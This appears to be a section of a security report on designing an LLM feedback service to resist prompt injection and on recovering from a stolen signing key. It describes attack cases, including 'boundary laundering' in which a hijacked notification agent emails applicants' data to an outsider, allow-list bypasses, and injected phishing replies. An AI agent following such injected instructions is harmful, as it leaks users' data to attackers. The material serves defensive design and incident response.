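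Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo they had adapted for groups of agents, with 949 attempts for each model and set-up. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 per cent with it. They ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the test covers attacks that change the plan, but not attacks that leak data through a legitimate plan.

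### When one agent's output becomes another's instructions

All the attacks that still succeeded against CaMeL had the same cause, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call *boundary laundering*. In their demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a colleague a Slack summary of some job applications. The coordinator gets the applications from a database agent and passes a summary to a notification agent. CaMeL protects each agent separately. An attacker has put an instruction in the database, but it doesn't affect the database agent or the coordinator because neither agent's planner receives the text.

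The coordinator then inserts the summary into the sentence it sends to the notification agent. That agent's planner treats the whole sentence, including the attacker's instruction, as a request from its user, so it emails the applicants' details to an outside address as well as messaging Julie.

Peters-Gill and colleagues' fix, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner can refer to the data by name but never reads it. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any of the five models. It lowered AssetOpsBench scores by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

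The licence company has the same kind of boundary wherever a ticket passes to a programmer's coding assistant, which may treat the reader's summary as the programmer's own words. The summary has to stay labelled as untrusted after it leaves the feedback service. Few bug trackers can carry such a label, so in practice the assistant needs its own restrictions.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) defines a small programming language for agents and proves that changes to untrusted data cannot affect any value the program treats as trusted. According to Peters-Gill and colleagues, the paper also found that CaMeL's interpreter does not guarantee this. Suppose a plan marks a ticket "not urgent" and changes the mark only if the reader reports a crash. If the reader reports no crash, the mark keeps its trusted tag, even though the ticket determined its value. Multi-CaMeL has the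 same flaw, so its result of zero is only a test result for programs that did not depend on the flaw. The supporting proof assumes an interpreter that nobody has finished yet.

CaMeLoT checks a CaMeL plan before it runs. It converts the plan into a map of every path the program could take, then uses an established verification tool to test the map against the operator's rules. One sample plan reads some messages, has a reader extract Bob's email address from them, and sends a message to that address. If the rules required recipients to be trusted, the checker would reject this plan. It then describes the path that breaks the rule, and the planner can try to repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified treatment of loops may block some safe plans. They intend CaMeLoT to work alongside CaMeL's own checks, since some facts, such as who may read a particular file,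 may be known only when the program runs. For a feedback service with a fixed plan, a developer would need such a check only after changing the plan.

### Destination allow-lists

Willison considers the outward channel generally the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. If a system has to contact other servers, ordinary code can restrict it to an allow-list of destinations, whatever the model has processed. In Rahman and Kim's tests, such a list stopped every attack that depended on sending the token to an outside server.

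The list fails if an attacker can collect data from an address on it, as the cases involving Superhuman and Claude Cowork showed. Google's Antigravity had a more direct gap. Its browser tool could open only approved sites, but the default list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and record the requests sent to it. Google probably included the site to help developers test their programs.

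Before approving an address, the operator has to check whether outsiders could read data sent to it. Large shared services usually fail this test because strangers have accounts there too. The operator also has to remove addresses whose owners have let them lapse, as Salesforce found with ForcedLeak. The list of approved addresses has to apply to every program the model can start, since restricting the browser doesn't stop a command from opening its own connection.

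A feedback reader needs to connect only to its model provider, so the process that runs it should have no other network access. A credential broker can ensure that the reader's requests use the company's account and not an attacker's.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub's Agentic Workflows, the feature involved in the GitLost demonstration, apply several of these ideas. A project describes a job in plain text, such as sorting new issues, and an agent carries it out when an issue arrives. According to Expert Insights, GitHub's security guidance is to limit the agent's permissions and its access to secrets, and to use separate "safe output" jobs for privileged write operations. For example, the agent can propose a comment, but another job with its own permissions posts it.

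This separation limits the harm an injection can do. A hijacked agent cannot change code if no output job accepts code changes, and it cannot leak a publishing token that is not in its environment.

The separation does not determine what the agent may read or what a permitted comment may contain. In GitLost, the agent could read private repositories, read a stranger's issue and post public comments, which together made up the trifecta. As in Hardy's confused deputy, the agent's permission was valid, but nobody had meant a stranger to use it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise distinguishes having a valid credential from being authorized to take a specific action.

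A safer workflow for public issues would have access only to the repository where the issue appeared. It could then publish only what was already public, but it could no longer connect a bug report with private code or earlier internal discussions.

### The licence company's redesigned form

The company can now rebuild its analysis step around a single reader. When a ticket arrives, the code starts a new model call, the reader, with only the label definitions and the ticket in its context. The reader returns a label, an urgency score and a short summary. The code checks that the label is on the list, the score is between 1 and 10, and the summary is below a maximum length. If any check fails, the ticket goes to a member of staff without a label.

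The code then chooses the reply template that matches the label and fills in the current version number and download address. The model writes none of the reply. The template for billing questions links to the page for lost licences, and the separate licence service handles everything on that page.

| Change | Attack it stops | Function it costs |
|---|---|---|
| One reader call per ticket | A ticket that alters the labels of other tickets or reveals their contents | Spotting duplicates; saving money by processing tickets in batches |
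| No configuration, help pages or account data in the context | Theft of a key or another customer's data through any output | Answers based on help pages or the customer's history |
| Code checks the label and score | Free text hidden in a field that other programs rely on | Labels that nobody thought of in advance |
| Staff see the summary as plain text | Secrets leaving through images or link previews | Clickable links and formatting |
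| Replies from templates | Messages that an attacker composes and the company sends | Answers to the customer's specific question |
| One permitted destination | A hijacked process sending data to an attacker's server | Looking up error messages on the web |
| Separate process for signing | Forged licences through signing misuse | Replacing a lost licence within the same conversation |

The templates prevent an attack that doesn't involve the key. Many feedback forms accept any email address, so an attacker could enter a victim's address and use an injection to make the model write a convincing payment request, which would arrive from the company's real mail server. With templates, the victim would get a puzzling but harmless note about a bug report.

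The summary is the weakest part of the design because it is the only free text left. Displaying it as plain text prevents it from loading images, and staff can read the original message next to it. The company could drop the summary, and staff would lose little when tickets are short. If the company keeps it, it should not pass the summary to another model as an instruction.

An injection can still falsify the label, score or summary. The policies in FIDES and CaMeL would not prevent this either, because the reader would still be performing a permitted task, though incorrectly. However, a sudden rise in urgent tickets would be easy to notice. The status page can keep showing the label and score, because they cannot reveal anything about a key that the reader never received.

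### The cost in flexibility

The main objection to these designs is that they remove much of what makes language models useful. People choose a language model over an older classifier partly because it can answer questions nobody anticipated, and these designs prevent this. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) openly accepts this limitation. Its abstract, as quoted by Willison, says the patterns constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks" and calls the result a valuable trade-off.

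Benchmarks suggest that these restrictions make general assistants complete far fewer tasks. Running on GPT-4o with its checks enabled, FIDES completed about three-fifths as many tasks as an unprotected planner. Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are designed to prevent. Better planning cannot recover those tasks. The user would have to confirm that the file is trustworthy or do the task without the agent.

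Stronger models avoid some of the other failures. The average loss falls from 21.6 points to 13.4 for the two strongest models, which suggests that better planners predict more of what they will need. But 13.4 points is still a substantial loss, and the trend comes from only five models.

A feedback service should lose much less than an assistant does by fixing the plan in advance. An assistant has to deal with whatever its user asks for next, but the licence company wants the same few results from every ticket. The company would mainly lose personal replies, and it could recover some of that by having a model draft answers for staff to edit and send. These drafts could again carry data out, since staff might approve them too quickly. As long as the drafting model has no secrets in its context, a careless approval could send out a bad answer but not a key.

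Another reply to the objection is to keep the flexibility and add more layers of imperfect protection. Willison discusses an article in *The Economist* that compares building software on language models to Victorian engineering. Victorian engineers could not rely on the quality of their iron, so they made their bridges stronger than necessary, and the article suggests that AI developers should likewise plan for failure instead of expecting to eliminate it. Willison likes the comparison in general but rejects it for security. He argues that if 1 per cent of attacks get through, an attacker will look for that 1 per cent, whereas flaws in iron occur by chance.

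Both arguments apply to the licence company's form. Layers of imperfect protection are enough for labels and draft replies, but access to the signing key needs a restriction that the text of a ticket cannot change.

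## What a stolen signing key permits, and how to detect and recover from the theft

The licence company's new design protects its next key, but copies of the old one may remain in logs, at the model provider or in a stranger's inbox. The company has to find out whether anyone is using the old key, and make it useless either way.

### Damage by what the key signs

A thief with the licence-signing key can make an enterprise licence in any name, with an expiry date decades away. The desktop program accepts it, and the company loses a sale without knowing it. This is one of the milder cases, because nobody else's data or computer is at risk.

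A thief who steals a key that signs login tokens can forge a token and log in as any user, including an administrator. The thief needs no password or second proof of identity, because the server treats the token as evidence that the user has already passed those checks. The attacker in AppSec Labs' unconfirmed account logged in with a forged administrator token.

Services also sign messages to each other. For example, a shop's payment service may sign a message confirming that an order is paid, and the warehouse's system then has the goods shipped. A thief with the payment service's key could order goods for free, and no person would read the forged message. If the two services share an HMAC secret, the thief can steal it from either one.

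A thief who has a document-signing key can issue contracts or invoices in the owner's name. Because people may rely on a signed contract for years, the thief can also backdate one and leave the owner to prove that the signature is a forgery.

Theft of a key that signs software releases or updates can do the most harm, because the forged data is a program that runs on customers' computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *eScan Antivirus Supply Chain Breach Delivers Signed Malware* (2026) describes how attackers used an antivirus company's update system in January 2026 to send malicious updates, reportedly signed with the company's certificate. The malware gave the attackers remote access and blocked connections to the update servers, so infected computers could not receive an automatic fix. These attackers also controlled the delivery system, whereas someone with only the key would still have to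 persuade people to install the forged program, perhaps through a fake download site.

### Why verifiers notice nothing

A forgery made with the real private key passes verification, so the desktop program, the login server and the warehouse all accept it. Ryan Galluzzo says in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that this makes attacks much harder to detect and deal with. Galluzzo co-wrote NIST's *Protecting Tokens and Assertions* (2025), a draft guide for cloud providers.

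A serious fault in a signing key can go unnoticed for a long time because the signatures are still valid. eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, signs certificates that state which public key belongs to which website or software publisher. In April 2025 a script cut eight of its private keys to a single byte each, so anyone could find them by trying every number below 256. The Hacker News' *eMudhra Revokes 8 More CAs It Previously Declared Unaffected by Key Compromise* (2026) reports that its staff worked out all eight keys, the smallest of which was 4, from the public certificates.

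The weak keys produced valid signatures, and their certificates passed two audit cycles before an outside researcher reported the problem in October 2026. eMudhra had missed an earlier sign in June 2025, when some signatures on its lists of revoked certificates failed to verify. It fixed them by re-signing the lists with the weak keys, which matched the certificates.

### The Storm-0558 intrusion

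In 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens, without any prompt injection. Several sources link the group to the Chinese government. The tokens gave it access to mailboxes at 22 organisations and to 503 related personal accounts. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main report on the intrusion is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel.

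The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. Microsoft had no system to alert them to the age of active keys.

The key should also have worked only for consumer accounts. But Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys in one list, and the software that checked tokens for business email did not distinguish between them. As a result, someone with one consumer key could open almost any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

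The State Department discovered the intrusion in June 2023. Its security staff had written a rule that flagged unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft provided only with a premium licence. The rule did not examine signatures, so it could only detect what the intruders did after they logged in. It had raised false alarms before, but the staff investigated this alert anyway.

Microsoft examined 46 theories of how the group had obtained the key. In September 2023 it said the most likely source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It had not found a crash dump containing the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. By the end of the Cyber Safety Review Board's review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had stolen the key. The Board considers this much worse than losing a key in a known way, because the owner cannot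 tell whether the thief could do it again.

### OpenAI's replaced certificates

OpenAI replaced the signing certificates for its Mac apps twice in spring 2026, after two attacks on code libraries that did not involve prompt injection. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) describes the earlier attack, on a widely used library called Axios. On 31 March, an automated workflow that signed OpenAI's apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The workflow had access to the signing certificate and to the credentials for *notarization*, Apple's approval of an app, without which macOS blocks it by default.

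OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not stolen the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran and when the workflow received the certificate. It replaced the certificate anyway. It also confirmed that every notarization under the old certificate was expected, and found no sign of misuse.

In May, malware in another library, TanStack, infected two employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says that the attackers copied a limited set of credentials from code repositories, and that the affected repositories contained signing certificates. OpenAI had been introducing protections since the Axios attack, but those two computers did not have them yet. It again replaced the certificates and found no malware signed with them. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, though it hired an outside firm to help investigate.

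Short-lived credentials can still be stolen while they are valid, as happened to TanStack. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) quotes TanStack's developers as saying that the attacker got their build system to steal its own publishing token as soon as the token was created.

### Canary keys and access alerts

A *canary key* is a fake key that an operator plants so that its appearance or use reveals a leak. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes decoy servers holding files that appear to contain cloud credentials. When a thief tries one of these credentials at Amazon, it triggers an alert, and the decoy server's records show which address took the file. The Dragos experiment used the same idea in prompts.

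The licence company should plant a fake cloud credential next to the signing key, because a thief who copies the whole file may well try the credential too. A fake signing key is less useful as bait, because a thief can test it offline and throw it away.

The company can also put a canary, a distinctive fake key, in the configuration file that the analysis step should no longer be able to open, and scan every prompt and reply for it. A match means the separation has failed. The scanner can safely store an exact copy of the fake key, which it couldn't do with the real one, but an injection could still get a re-encoded copy past it.

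Alerts on access to the real key are useful when few programs need to use it. If only the licence service should request signatures, the company can investigate any request from elsewhere. Such an alert would have been useless in the old design, because the service read the configuration for every ticket and stealing the key through a reply required no extra access.

Access logs also need to be kept long enough to investigate a theft. Microsoft could not establish how its key was stolen, and its standard practice was to keep logs for 30 days. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud providers log all access to private keys and keep the logs until at least two years after the key expires. It suggests keeping some valuable logs for ten years.

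### Public logs of signatures

Certificate authorities record the website certificates they issue in public Certificate Transparency logs, where anyone can search for forgeries. Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised* reports that no website certificates signed with the weak keys appeared in these logs before Chrome blocked them. Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) notes that this does not rule out all misuse. A thief can sign a certificate without submitting it to a log, and software that does not check the logs would still accept it. Two of the eight keys were for code signing, which these logs do not cover.

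Detecting misuse also requires someone to look for it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that a certificate authority issued without permission for one of Cloudflare's IP addresses between February 2024 and August 2025. The authority said it had made them for internal tests. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders and admits it should have caught them earlier.

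### Comparing licences in use with the signing record

The licence company has no public log, but it can compare the licences people use with the ones it signed. For each signature, it needs to record a hash of the whole licence file, the time, and the purchase that justified the signature. It can collect licences in use from support tickets, update requests and piracy sites.

Suppose a crash report arrives with an enterprise licence that expires in 2060. The public key verifies the signature, so somebody signed the licence with the company's private key. A support worker computes the file's hash and looks it up.

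| Signing record | Purchase | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the licence | Matches | A genuine licence, or a copy of one |
| Contains the licence | None matches | Signing misuse: the service signed it for an attacker |
| Does not contain the licence | Irrelevant | A stolen key, if the record is complete |

The worker should compare the whole file, not just the customer's name or licence number, because a forger can copy those from a real customer.

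A missing entry proves theft only if the record covers every signature. The old service may have signed licences without recording them, so the company would first have to reconstruct the list from purchases and sent emails. In the new design, an attacker who steals the licence service's credential can send requests directly to the key service. The resulting licences will be missing from the licence service's record even though the key never left the hardware, so the company also has to check the key service's log. Requests there that the licence service did not make are evidence of signing misuse.

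An attacker can also abuse genuine orders, in which case the records may match. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) describes an attack on DigiCert, a certificate authority. The attacker used the customer chat to send support staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot, and the file infected two staff computers. The attacker then found codes for orders that DigiCert had approved but not delivered, and used them to obtain real code-signing certificates.

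DigiCert linked 27 certificates to the attacker and learned of 11 from outsiders who had connected them to malware. Comparing the certificates with approved orders would presumably have revealed nothing wrong. The licence company would have the same problem if an attacker diverted a legitimate reissue to a new email address, so it should also record where it sent each licence.

The company may also miss forgeries because it sees only some of the licences in use. If it sees 5 per cent of them, and forged licences are as likely to turn up as genuine ones, it has a 5 per cent chance of finding any particular forgery. If there are 20 forgeries, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. The company will probably catch a thief who sells forged licences widely, but not one who uses a single forged licence on an offline computer.

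A login service can do better because it handles every token. Google records many of its tokens in a database when it issues them and checks the database when somebody presents one. A forged token fails this check, even if it is correctly signed, because it is not in the database. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends these *stateful tokens*, but they do not work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's logins.

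### Stopping the leak and keeping the evidence

If the licence company suspects a theft, it should first switch off the analysis step. The form can stay open while staff handle tickets by hand. The company should also stop signing with the old key.

The organization should copy the tickets, prompts, replies, labels and logs before routine deletion removes any of them. These copies contain the key, so only the investigators should have access to them. The investigators can run the output scanner's public-key test on every past reply. A match would identify the ticket that exposed the key. Finding no match would prove little, since a reply might have contained the key in another form or a thief might have copied it from a log.

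The company should replace the key without waiting for proof of theft. OpenAI did so even though it thought theft unlikely, and eMudhra eventually applied a similar standard to eight other keys. Those keys were at full strength, and eMudhra had publicly called them unaffected, but it later found that the same script had put their secret parts in an ordinary computer's memory. It also found that it could not show it had followed its own rules for handling them. According to The Hacker News, it revoked the certificates for those keys in November. The licence company's key was in far more places, including other companies' systems.

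### Issuing and distributing a new key

The company creates the new key in its key service and puts the matching public key in a new version of the desktop program. Before release, somebody should check that the public key in the program matches the one in the key service. eMudhra did not compare them, and a test signature would not have exposed its mistake because the weak keys also made valid signatures.

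Customers then need a trustworthy way to get the update. If the company had used the same key for licences and updates, the thief could sign a fake update that looked genuine. The company would have to send customers to its website for a fresh copy.

Customers may also mistake the announcement for a scam. Some victims of Storm-0558 ignored Microsoft's warnings because they thought the messages might be spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought his looked suspicious and changed his password without using the link in the message. OpenAI told users to update only within its apps or from its official pages, and the licence company could give the same advice.

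Business customers may have to change their own settings. OpenAI told organisations with a list of permitted Mac apps to update any rule based on the old certificate's fingerprint. It said rules based on its developer number might still work.

The new public key has to reach customers before their programs reject the old one, or paying customers will be locked out. In April, OpenAI allowed about four weeks before revocation, because after that macOS might block new downloads and first launches of its older apps. OpenAI could wait because it had already stopped new notarizations under the old certificate, so macOS would block a forged app by default. It also promised to revoke sooner if it found misuse. The licence company has no second barrier like this, but waiting a few weeks would mean lost sales rather than malware on customers' computers.

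### Making verifiers reject the old key

Verifiers do not reject a key just because its owner has stopped signing with it. Microsoft's systems accepted the 2016 key more than two years after its planned retirement. Many servers also cache public keys or earlier decisions to trust a token, and may use them after the owner withdraws the key. Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on 24 June 2023 and had to clear cached data from other systems. It then saw the group turn to phishing to regain access, which suggested that the forged tokens no longer worked.

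A verifier with an internet connection can query the issuer about each certificate or download a list of revoked ones. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) explains that Firefox updates its list every 12 hours and checks it on the user's computer, so the check doesn't reveal to any outside server which sites the user visits.

The eMudhra case shows how widely the delay can vary. The dates below come from Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*, iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* and hoakley's *Compromised eMudhra certificates, an update* (2026). The researcher reported the weak keys on 17 October 2026.

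| Verifier | When it rejected the weak keys |
|---|---|
| Chrome and Firefox | Within hours |
| Safari and other apps that use Apple's own checks | 19 October |
| Microsoft's systems | 20 October |
| Command-line tools on recent macOS versions | With an update released on 9 November |
| Command-line tools on macOS 10.15 to 14 | With an update released on 20 November |
| Command-line tools on older macOS versions | When the owner removes the certificates by hand |
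| Programs written in the Go language | When their developers rebuild them with a corrected version |

For three weeks, one program on a Mac could therefore accept a certificate that another program on the same Mac rejected. Mint adds that embedded devices, smart-home products and outdated operating systems may still trust the keys.

Recovery is slow for the licence company's program, because its public key is built in and a computer that never goes online may never get the new version. Expiry dates don't help, because the thief chooses the date on each forged licence. The company can stop supporting the old version, but it can't stop people from running it.

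### Deciding which earlier signatures to trust

A program that rejects the old key also rejects every genuine licence signed with it. The company cannot tell genuine licences from forgeries by their dates, because a thief can put any date in a forgery.

A *trusted timestamp* solves this problem if the signer obtained one when signing. The signer sends a hash of the signature to an independent service, which adds the current time and signs both with its own key. If the key was stolen in June, a verifier can still accept signatures with timestamps from May. The owner needs a safe cut-off date, which Microsoft could not have given because it never learned when its key was stolen. If the key leaked through the prompt, the licence company could use the day the developer pasted the configuration into it, which may be long before the first known forgery.

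The company's licences have no trusted timestamps, but its records can serve the same purpose. It could sign every purchased licence again with the new key and email the files to its customers. Alternatively, the new version of the program could include the hashes of all genuine old licences and reject any other licence signed with the old key. A hash takes 32 bytes, so a list of 50,000 licences would add 1.6 megabytes, and most customers would notice no change.

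Owners without such records have to choose between rejecting genuine signatures and accepting forged ones. DigiCert revoked 33 certificates that it had not tied to the attacker, because it could not confirm that customers controlled them. OpenAI gave up the old signatures on its apps, which was practical because users could download newly signed copies. A signed contract is harder to replace, since the other party may not agree to sign again. Without a trusted timestamp, the owner may have to rely on other evidence of the contract's age, such as a copy that an independent archive received before the theft.
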